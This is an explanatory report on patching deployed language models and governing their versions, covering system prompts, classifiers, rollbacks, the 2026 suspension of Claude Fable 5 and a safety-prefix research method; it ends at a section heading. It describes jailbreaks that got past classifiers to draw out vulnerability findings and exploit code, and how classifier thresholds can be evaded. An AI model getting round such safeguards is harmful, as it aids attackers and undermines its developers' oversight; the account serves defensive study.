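# Patching AI models after release and governing their versions

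## What can be changed in a model after release

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies sell access to these models through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and keep changing them after launch, sometimes several times in a month. Some changes correct faults, such as flattering users or explaining how to break into a computer. Others make answers shorter, faster or cheaper to produce. Patching means correcting the behaviour of a model that people already use. Governing versions means keeping track of which model runs where and deciding when a changed model needs new safety tests.

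Both jobs are harder than they sound, partly because "the model" is usually several parts working together, and different people control different parts.

### Update, patch, upgrade and rollback

An update is any change a developer makes to a model, or to the system that serves it, after release. Suppose a chatbot tells parents to give small children twice the right dose of a fever medicine. If the developer makes the chatbot's answers shorter, that is an update, even though it has nothing to do with the dose.

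A patch is an update meant to correct a specific behaviour. If a model gives the wrong dose for a fever medicine, for example, the developer might add an instruction to take doses only from an official table, or train the model on corrected dosing answers. An upgrade replaces the model with a newer one, usually for broader reasons than fixing one error. The new model may get the fever medicine right, but it may get some other drug wrong. A rollback returns users to an earlier version. It helps only if that version gave the right dose, and it also removes any improvements made since.

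The term "patching" comes from software. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines it as any change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. The narrower sense of correcting a problem is more useful for language models, because a developer trying to fix one behaviour can at least check whether it went away.

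Companies use these terms loosely. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT, which is an upgrade by the definition above, but described the change under the title *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for June 2025 contain a clear example of a rollback. The company withdrew a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of answers, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

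### The parts of a deployed system

The central part of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text. Training sets them in two stages. The first, a long pass over large collections of text, gives the model its general knowledge and fluency. The second, post-training, typically uses example answers and judgements of which answers are better, and it shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Post-training changes the same numbers as the first stage, so nobody can remove it as a separate component and replace it with another.

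An AI product has other parts besides the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text. Safety classifiers are separate, smaller models that check requests or answers and can block them. Some products also have a router, which picks which of several models will answer. Ordinary software connects these parts, stores the conversation, gives the model access to tools such as web search, and sets how long the model may reason before it replies.

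### One request on its way through

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The question will pass through most of these parts, though the exact order differs between products.

The surrounding software handles a user's message before the model does, attaching the earlier conversation and a few settings. OpenAI controls this step in ChatGPT, while an outside company controls it in a product it has built on OpenAI's programming interface (the API, through which other programs send requests). A change at this step can make the model seem to have got worse. For example, on January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent reasoning at two settings, and mistakenly shortened it at a third, Extended, as well. People using Extended got less reasoning time for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored the old level.

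Anthropic had a longer run of trouble that spring with Claude Code, its programming tool. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a month of complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A notice inside the product explained this, but users still found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. Another was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning, once, from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had done things. Users could see the forgetfulness but had no way to see the cause. Customers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected. (The third change was to the system prompt, and it makes a better test of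 the software comparison further on.)

Next, the software puts the system prompt in front of the parent's question. In a consumer app, the developer writes this text; a company building on the API can write its own. In January 2026, OpenAI used the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and announced the change. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives only one version of the core prompt for current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, and omits the versions used in other chats. Anthropic's updates to these prompts do not apply to the API.

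A safety classifier may then inspect the question. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. If a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would flag some harmless requests. At launch, most questions related to biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a dosing question might well have gone there too. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model.

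Anthropic also said it planned to narrow the classifiers after launch, which it can do without changing the weights. Users would see a notice each time a request was diverted, but they could only guess that a threshold had changed from getting more or fewer notices. Anthropic sold the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved customers, with some of the safeguards lifted. Two products with the same weights can therefore behave quite differently.

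The next part that can change is the router, in systems that have one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models manually. The parent's question could therefore go to one model one month and another the next, without anyone at OpenAI making a decision about dosing questions. ChatGPT would name the active model if the parent asked.

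The weights, which produce the model's answers, can be retrained only by someone who holds them. For a hosted product, that is normally the developer. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve how it handled people in distress, and kept the name GPT-5 Instant. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, by the company's own measure.

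One model name can refer to two sets of weights at the same time. After the August 2026 release, people using GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat got a new version, while people using it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July version. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in its technical documentation. The products continued to diverge in October 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company moved chat to GPT-6 but left the models in Codex unchanged. Most paying chat users got a model called Sol, and free users got one called Luna. Judging by the documents listed on its *Deployment safety* page, OpenAI updated Luna three weeks later.

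Another classifier may check the answer before the parent reads it. This last step lets a developer release weights that it would not want to expose without such safeguards. OpenAI tests the model for disallowed content without the outer safeguards. In those tests, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol performed comparably to its predecessor except on gore and sexual content. For sexual content, the company added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from reaching users.

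### Hosted models and open-weight models

Everything so far concerns hosted models, which run on machines that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The developer can correct the dose once, and the next parent who asks gets the corrected answer without installing anything. The exception is versions the developer has promised to keep unchanged.

The same control allows much blunter measures. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of them for dangerous models: blocking particular users, capping how often people can call the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, or shutting the model down. Anthropic once suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it. The paper excludes openly released models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

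Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. People who download the files control nearly every step in handling the parent's request. They write the system prompt, decide whether to run a classifier, and can retrain the weights. If the developer discovers that the model gives the wrong dose, it can publish corrected files and a warning, but copies already on other people's machines will keep giving the wrong dose until their owners replace them.

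Some users want a model that does not change. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists stable access to the same version among the benefits of running a model locally, and notes that models behind an interface "can change without notice". The paper weighs this against the loss of oversight, since a developer cannot monitor a local copy and fine-tuning can override its safeguards. Taking the files off a download site limits new copies but does not affect existing ones.

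In a middle case, many people use open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, through a third company that hosts them. If the host adopts the new files, the change reaches all its customers, but the host, not Meta, decides whether to adopt them.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and quantization

Later sections rely on three ways of altering a model's weights, or of adding to them.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as correct answers about doses. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which makes it flexible but memory-intensive. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory required at 3.25 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights.

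A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to some of them. It replaces a large grid of numbers W with W + BA, where B and A are thin grids that together hold far fewer numbers than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, contains only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

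Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, like rounding prices to the nearest ten cents. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the memory needed to load Llama 3.1 405B from 810 gigabytes to 405, and the minimum number of Nvidia H100 chips from 11 to 8. The rounding changes the weights slightly, so the compressed copy can behave a little differently from the original.

### How far the comparison with software goes

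Part of the software routine carries over directly to AI models. Someone finds a fault, the vendor prepares a correction, and customers receive it. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) argue that vendors typically release major versions only once or twice a year and leave known safety gaps open in between. They propose a small file that customers could apply locally to the model they already have. For one 7-billion-parameter model, their patch adds 0.003% more parameters.

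Hosting a model also has a counterpart in conventional software. Souppaya and Scarfone describe companies that replace installed software with an online service so that the vendor handles the patching. The ordinary code around a model is itself software and can be patched as such. For example, the bug that kept erasing Claude's reasoning was in specific code, and Anthropic fixed it in a numbered release. The bug was still hard to catch; it had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

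If a model gives the wrong dose for a fever medicine, an engineer can't fix it by editing one line, because no line in the model states the dose. The model calculates its answer using a huge number of weights, which it also uses to answer questions about cooking and tax law. Retraining adjusts those weights until the model gives the right dose, but it may also change other answers.

Corrections also don't reliably remove a flaw completely. In ordinary software, a patch, update or upgrade may eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing any function, according to Souppaya and Scarfone. For AI systems, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. Its example is images with small alterations that make a classifier misread them, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. The paper also notes that conventional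 security has some unpatchable flaws, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. Anthropic similarly thinks it is probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It aims to make them take enough time and resources that they can be caught.

Anthropic's third Claude Code change shows that even a plain-English correction can have unintended effects. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy, so in April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no problem. After complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line four days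 after shipping it.

The repair was easy in that case because there was a line to delete. But the line was about length, and a reviewer could not have predicted from its wording that it would make the model worse at programming. Ordinary software patches break things too, and engineers test for that. They can also trace which functions depend on the code they changed, to get some idea of where to look. A developer who corrects what a model says about the dose of a fever medicine has no similar way to trace which other answers the change might affect.

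## Correcting a model that the lab still hosts

A lab that hosts its own model can correct it for everyone at once, so the time a correction takes depends mostly on how much the lab has to build first. Suppose again that a chatbot gives parents the wrong dose of a fever medicine. The lab can act within hours, but changing the model itself may take weeks.

### From switching off to retraining

Suspending the model is fastest because nothing has to be built. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off access to two models on the day a government order arrived. Parents stop getting the wrong dose, but they also lose everything else the chatbot did for them. If the model comes back unchanged, the fault is still in its weights.

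Editing the system prompt is nearly as quick. An engineer can add "take doses only from the official table" in a minute, and the new text can apply from the next conversation. Testing takes longer, and even weeks of it can miss damage, as happened with Anthropic's line about answer length. The weights still produce the wrong dose, and a user's wording may sometimes override the instruction. An edit to the consumer app's prompt also doesn't reach products that other companies build on the API.

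A rollback is also quick if the lab has kept the old version ready to run. OpenAI withdrew the faulty version of o4-mini in less than a week. A few weeks earlier, it had undone an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A rollback swaps all the weights, so it also brings back whatever was wrong with the old version.

Routing sends some requests to a different model, like a kind of rollback for those requests only. The lab could send dosing questions to an older model that answers them correctly and keep sending everything else to the current one. If the router already exists, this may need only a new rule. Neither model changes, though, and a dosing question that the router doesn't detect still goes to the faulty one.

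A safety classifier can block the wrong answer before the parent reads it. The lab can move the classifier's threshold by changing a setting, but it has to retrain the classifier to recognise something new. Anthropic took between two and three weeks to do this for one cybersecurity problem and "several weeks" for a larger revision in biology. The model behind the classifier is unchanged, so anyone who finds wording that the classifier misses will get the answer.

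New post-training is usually the slowest correction because the lab has to collect examples, train on them, and retest the whole model for side effects. It is the only one of these corrections that changes what the model has learned, but it may not work for every phrasing of a request.

Labs often combine safeguards in the model with safeguards in the system around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, covers both and describes their known limitations. A lab can impose a fast restriction while it works on a slower repair, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

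### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted product built on the same model, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It had taken both offline by Friday.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published while the model was still offline, adds that officials had heard of similar results from several other companies. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12. These barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to CNAS, the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI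 model.

The order was aimed at only some users and took effect at once. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government has given few details of its reasoning, but its concern is easy to infer. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that criminals could use it to attack critical networks. Officials had grown steadily more worried since then, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Fable 5 had the same abilities, and only its safeguards made it fit for general release. Within three days of its launch, a source that the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner"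 had bypassed those safeguards.

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. It first described the bypass as potentially narrow and said it had received only "verbal evidence". After reviewing the Amazon report, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before. The company concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, only "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that its safeguards blocked out of caution.

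If those results are right, the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers almost nothing new. The results are weaker evidence of what else the same technique might have drawn out of Fable 5. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. "Routine" describes the exploit code less well than the other outputs. In a more detailed account of its safeguards, published in early July, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

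On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the severity of what Amazon had found. The government's alarm on June 12 was still not unreasonable, since Anthropic by its own account had not yet seen written evidence. But a ban on all foreign nationals looks like a crude response when two weeks of testing could largely establish how severe the finding was.

The patch was a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that what gets through in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could already find the same vulnerabilities. So the patch probably did more to close a possible route to Fable 5's stronger abilities than to keep information about those vulnerabilities from attackers.

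The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after nineteen days.

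The 99% figure applies to one technique. FAR.AI, a safety research group outside the company, ran a better test of the safeguards as a whole. It estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after the relaunch, reports that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 held up. This result doesn't show that either model is unbreakable. Before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer tasks, according to CNAS's summary of the model's documentation.

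### The safety margin

Anthropic could block the Amazon technique only by also blocking more requests from honest programmers, because a classifier relies on how requests are worded. An engineer looking for security holes in their own code may type nearly the same words as an attacker looking for them in someone else's.

A simple classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it seems, and block everything above a cut-off. If the lab sets the cut-off where it thinks harm begins, attacks that look slightly less dangerous than they are will get through. So the lab sets the cut-off lower, and knowingly blocks a band of requests that are probably fine. Anthropic calls this band the "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

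Suppose programmers send 100,000 harmless requests in a day and attackers send 100 harmful ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of systems that look for something rare.

| Classifier | Attacks blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 80 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Cut-off at 50 | 99 | 5,000 |
| Retrained, with a new cut-off | 99 | 750 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 50 stops nine more attacks but also blocks 4,000 more harmless requests, about 444 for each extra attack stopped. At the lower cut-off, the classifier still blocks only 5% of harmless requests, but because these outnumber attacks a thousand to one, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

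Whether that is a good trade depends on what the nine attacks could do. Interrupting 4,000 programmers is hard to justify if the attacks would deface a few websites, but it may be justified if one of them could shut down a hospital's computers. A fallback model also makes false positives less disruptive, since the programmer still gets an answer from a weaker model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose an attack would normally score 90, and clever wording lowers its score to 60. A cut-off of 50 would still catch it, but a cut-off of 80 would not. A request that was only slightly suspicious to begin with might get through either way. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category, because they unlocked behaviour in the margin or in ambiguous territory, but not in the harmful core. It regards a narrow jailbreak, which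 unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, as more serious, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them, as the most serious.

Some requests stay ambiguous however good the classifier is. For instance, penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and their requests are supposed to resemble a criminal's. Anthropic notes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it, which the request may not show. The company says it will block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

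### Loosening the safeguards again

A lab can reduce a classifier's false positives by raising its cut-off, which lets more attacks through, or by training a classifier that is better at telling attacks from harmless requests. Anthropic says it took the second approach for biology.

The launch classifiers had blocked almost all biology questions because Anthropic's own assessments had found that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the company did not yet have a classifier that could separate such requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company chose to release the model with a very broad block and refine the classifier afterwards.

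Anthropic released the refined classifier on August 7. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In the company's tests, requests about biology fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom with much less risk of being switched to the weaker model, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

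Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked on Fable 5 and went to Claude Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't by itself show that the classifier improved. In the invented example, raising the cut-off from 50 back to 80 removes 80% of the false positives but also lets nine more attacks through. To judge whether the classifier improved, an outsider would also need its catch rate for harmful requests before and after the change, which Anthropic didn't publish. The company says only that it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Its account of how it rewrote the rules makes a real improvement plausible.

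On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced further safeguard changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, and 85% fewer for medical and biology questions. The biology figure matches the August one, so it probably describes the same improvement. The cybersecurity change at least partly offset the July patch, which had made interruptions more common for programmers.

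Customers had been pushing for this. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A lab constantly hears about false positives from customers who may leave, but it may never learn of an attack that its classifier missed. Over time, this could lead a lab to loosen its safeguards more than the evidence warrants. Published catch rates would be one way to check whether it had.

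### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The argument in June was largely about severity, which the two sides had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

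The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts scores high, and output that needs an expert to sort the good from the bad scores lower.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
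- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One already posted online gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find gets zero.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes worse when combined with another one. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

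Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers something extremely valuable. Finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner already detects it, so the score falls to zero even though the model does the same thing.

That seems right for Log4Shell, but anyone who accepts the scale has also largely accepted Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If weaker models really could do everything in the Amazon report, the bypass scores at or near zero for capability gain, and the rest hardly matters. A government might reasonably care that a safeguard the lab had presented as very strong failed within days, which the scale doesn't measure.

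Comparing each jailbreak with what is already available also means that its score can drop even though the model it targets hasn't changed. If a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of the well-protected model adds little to what attackers can do. The lower score is a sensible guide to which bug to fix first, but if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

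CNAS had proposed a different set of four measures a few days earlier. Three resemble Anthropic's: roughly, how widely the technique works, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could reproduce it. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's draft doesn't score this separately, which seems a real omission because an attack on a company's network takes many steps. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than the lab, to reproduce and grade reported jailbreaks. The government's response could then range from asking for a patch, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public.

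A severity score is useful only if someone reports the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for such flaws. Anthropic opened a reporting programme when it relaunched Fable 5, but one company's channel doesn't help a researcher whose technique works on several companies' models.

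On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The system is close to Anthropic's draft and follows the style of CVSS, which security teams use to rank software flaws. It was still a proposal then, and such ratings help governments and labs only once several of them use the same one.

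### What labs took from a 2023 plan

Much of what happened in June 2026 followed a process proposed three years earlier. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues adapted the way security teams handle break-ins into four stages for dealing with a dangerous model. During preparation, the lab decides what would trigger a restriction, who can order it and what customers will use in the meantime. During monitoring, it watches how people use the model and passes worrying cases to those decision makers. During execution, it applies the restriction and tells customers and regulators. During recovery, it repairs the model, restores service and works out what went wrong.

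They illustrated the plan with an imaginary company whose model turns up in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of requests customers can make per hour, but exempts emergency services and other critical users it has approved in advance. It lifts the limit months later, after adding other protections. In the real case, too, operators of critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5, and Anthropic built a new safeguard before reopening. The main difference is that the imaginary company chooses to act, while Anthropic suspended its models because the government left it no practical alternative.

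O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that labs might hesitate to restrict a model, since doing so can damage a lab's reputation, reduce its revenue and expose it to legal claims. Labs also face a coordination problem, because a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose ground to competitors that leave theirs running. Anthropic's reluctance in June fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it, since the company also seemed to have a sincere technical reason to think the bypass was minor. OpenAI's withdrawal of o4-mini a year earlier shows that labs sometimes act unprompted, at least when the older version is nearly as good and the lab has little to lose.

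Labs have since adopted several of the plan's recommendations, at least in part. One was to set up dedicated response teams, modelled on the security centres that many large companies staff around the clock. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day, and that it would start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Another recommendation was that customers should have something to switch to. Fable 5 can fall back to an older model when a single request is blocked, but this doesn't cover a shutdown of the whole service.

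All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's later *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities. A lab can use this information to patch its model against a technique that attackers first tried on a competitor.

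The 2023 plan also called for labs, standards bodies and policymakers to develop a common approach to withdrawing and restricting models. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. A shared rule on when to withdraw a model would ease the competitive problem for those three, but it would not bind other developers. The companies would also still judge their own cases, which the government refused to let Anthropic do in June.

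## Small patches inside the model: prefixes, adapters and weight edits

Researchers have tried to get some of the effect of new post-training with much less work, by training a small add-on to the model or computing a change to a few of its weights. These patches take minutes or hours to make, and some fit in a file of a few megabytes. But they interfere with each other and with later training in ways that ordinary software patches mostly don't.

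### Training a safety prefix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023), each list has 4,096 numbers. The rest of the model works only on these lists, so a developer can put extra lists that match no words in front of the user's question and adjust their numbers until the model behaves differently.

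Arif and colleagues proposed a small patch, called a safety policy patch, for customers to apply locally. It is a grid of numbers, P, with 50 rows of 4,096 numbers, and each row stands in for one token. The model receives P followed by the embeddings of the user's text, and its own weights stay frozen. The patch contains 204,800 numbers, which is 0.003% of the roughly 6.7 billion in the model.

A prefix P is a set of numbers placed in front of the question, and training can set them to any values that help. A system prompt also goes in front of the question, but an engineer has to guess which words will work.

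The method needs a second model that already behaves well, called the reference model. Ideally, P would make the patched model's next-token probabilities match those of the reference model as closely as possible, averaged over many questions x:

P* = the P that minimises the average of KL( reference(· | x) ‖ patched(· | P, x) )

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. To compute it here, a developer needs the reference model's probability for every possible next token, which an API often doesn't provide. Arif and colleagues avoid this requirement by training in two stages that need only the reference model's written answers.

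The first stage is supervised. The reference model answers each question, and training adjusts P so that the original model becomes more likely to produce the same answer y, one token at a time:

L₁(P) = − Σ log p( yₜ | P, x, earlier tokens of y )

The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same question: a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the original model. With p for the original model's probability of an answer and p₊ for the patched model's, the loss for one pair is

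L₂(P) = − log σ( β × [ log( p₊(safe) / p(safe) ) − log( p₊(unsafe) / p(unsafe) ) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the main experiments. If the patch has changed neither probability, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the patch makes the safe answer about 7 times as likely as before and the unsafe one about one-twentieth as likely, the bracket is roughly 2 + 3 = 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. For the toxicity patch, the researchers kept only clear-cut pairs, in which the unsafe answer scored at least 0.3 higher on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

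Neither stage works well alone. After supervised training alone, the model wrote fluently but stayed nearly as toxic as before, and it favoured the safe answer in a pair about half the time, no better than chance. Preference training alone cut toxicity but badly damaged the writing. This may be because the loss depends only on the gap between two answers and does not directly reward sensible text. Running supervised training first gives preference training a fluent model to start from.

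The finished patch is a 4.71-megabyte file, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the whole model. Training it took 1,079 examples and 1.7 GPU-hours. Arif and colleagues compare that time with the roughly 96 GPU-hours needed to train the reference model, and report a 56-fold saving. But a vendor without a safe reference model would first have to build or rent one. The reference model can come from a different model family. Llama-2 patches trained on answers from Aya-23, a multilingual model, did better than those trained on answers from a detoxified Llama-2.

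### Tests on toxicity, bias and refusals

The researchers tested toxicity with prompts that tend to draw abusive continuations. The first four columns of figures below give the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in five tries. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, before and after patching.

| Model | Unpatched | Written safety instruction | Prefix | Reference model | MMLU |
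|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

The prefix worked far better than a written instruction, which slightly raised the rate in two of the models. The two Llama models kept almost all of their general ability. Aya-23 had the largest safety gain but lost more than five points on MMLU, and its score on the computer security subject fell from 66% to 52%. All three patched models also wrote less fluently, as measured by perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text).

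The exact rates in the table are less reliable than they look. For Llama-2-7B with the toxicity patch, Arif and colleagues report 18.3% in the table, but 12.5% and 43% in two other tests that each allowed 25 tries per prompt. More tries give a model more chances to fail, so the 12.5% figure is hard to explain unless the patches came from different training runs. Even 43% is a large improvement on the unpatched model, but a vendor couldn't promise customers a specific rate.

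The bias experiment used openings such as "My friend likes collecting, and". The share of continuations containing a gendered word fell from around 30% to 1% or less in three models. A second measure compares the model's probabilities for male and female words, with 0 meaning balanced. Although the patch stopped Vicuna-13B, the largest model in the study, from writing "he" or "she", it barely changed which one the model leaned towards. Its score moved only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model reached 0.14.

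The sample answers are also a bit worrying. The patched Vicuna-7B continued two different openings, one about collecting and one about the colour grey, with the same sentences about a "very social and outgoing" friend. A model can score perfectly on a count of gendered words even if it repeats a stock answer.

To test refusals, the researchers first fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, which made them more willing to help with harmful requests. The patch then cut the attack success rate on 320 harmful requests from about 70% to zero in every model. With a written instruction instead of the patch, the rate was between 28% and 57%. The patch also blocked every attempt at three kinds of jailbreak that had always worked on the unpatched models.

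A model that refused every request would get the same perfect score. The patch was trained to imitate refusals, and the researchers didn't measure how often the patched model refused harmless requests, so it might also have refused a parent asking about fever medicine. Llama Guard 3, the classifier that graded the answers, had also picked the training pairs. These zeros show that a tiny prefix can make a compliant model refuse, but not that the patched model can distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

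### Putting several prefixes on one model

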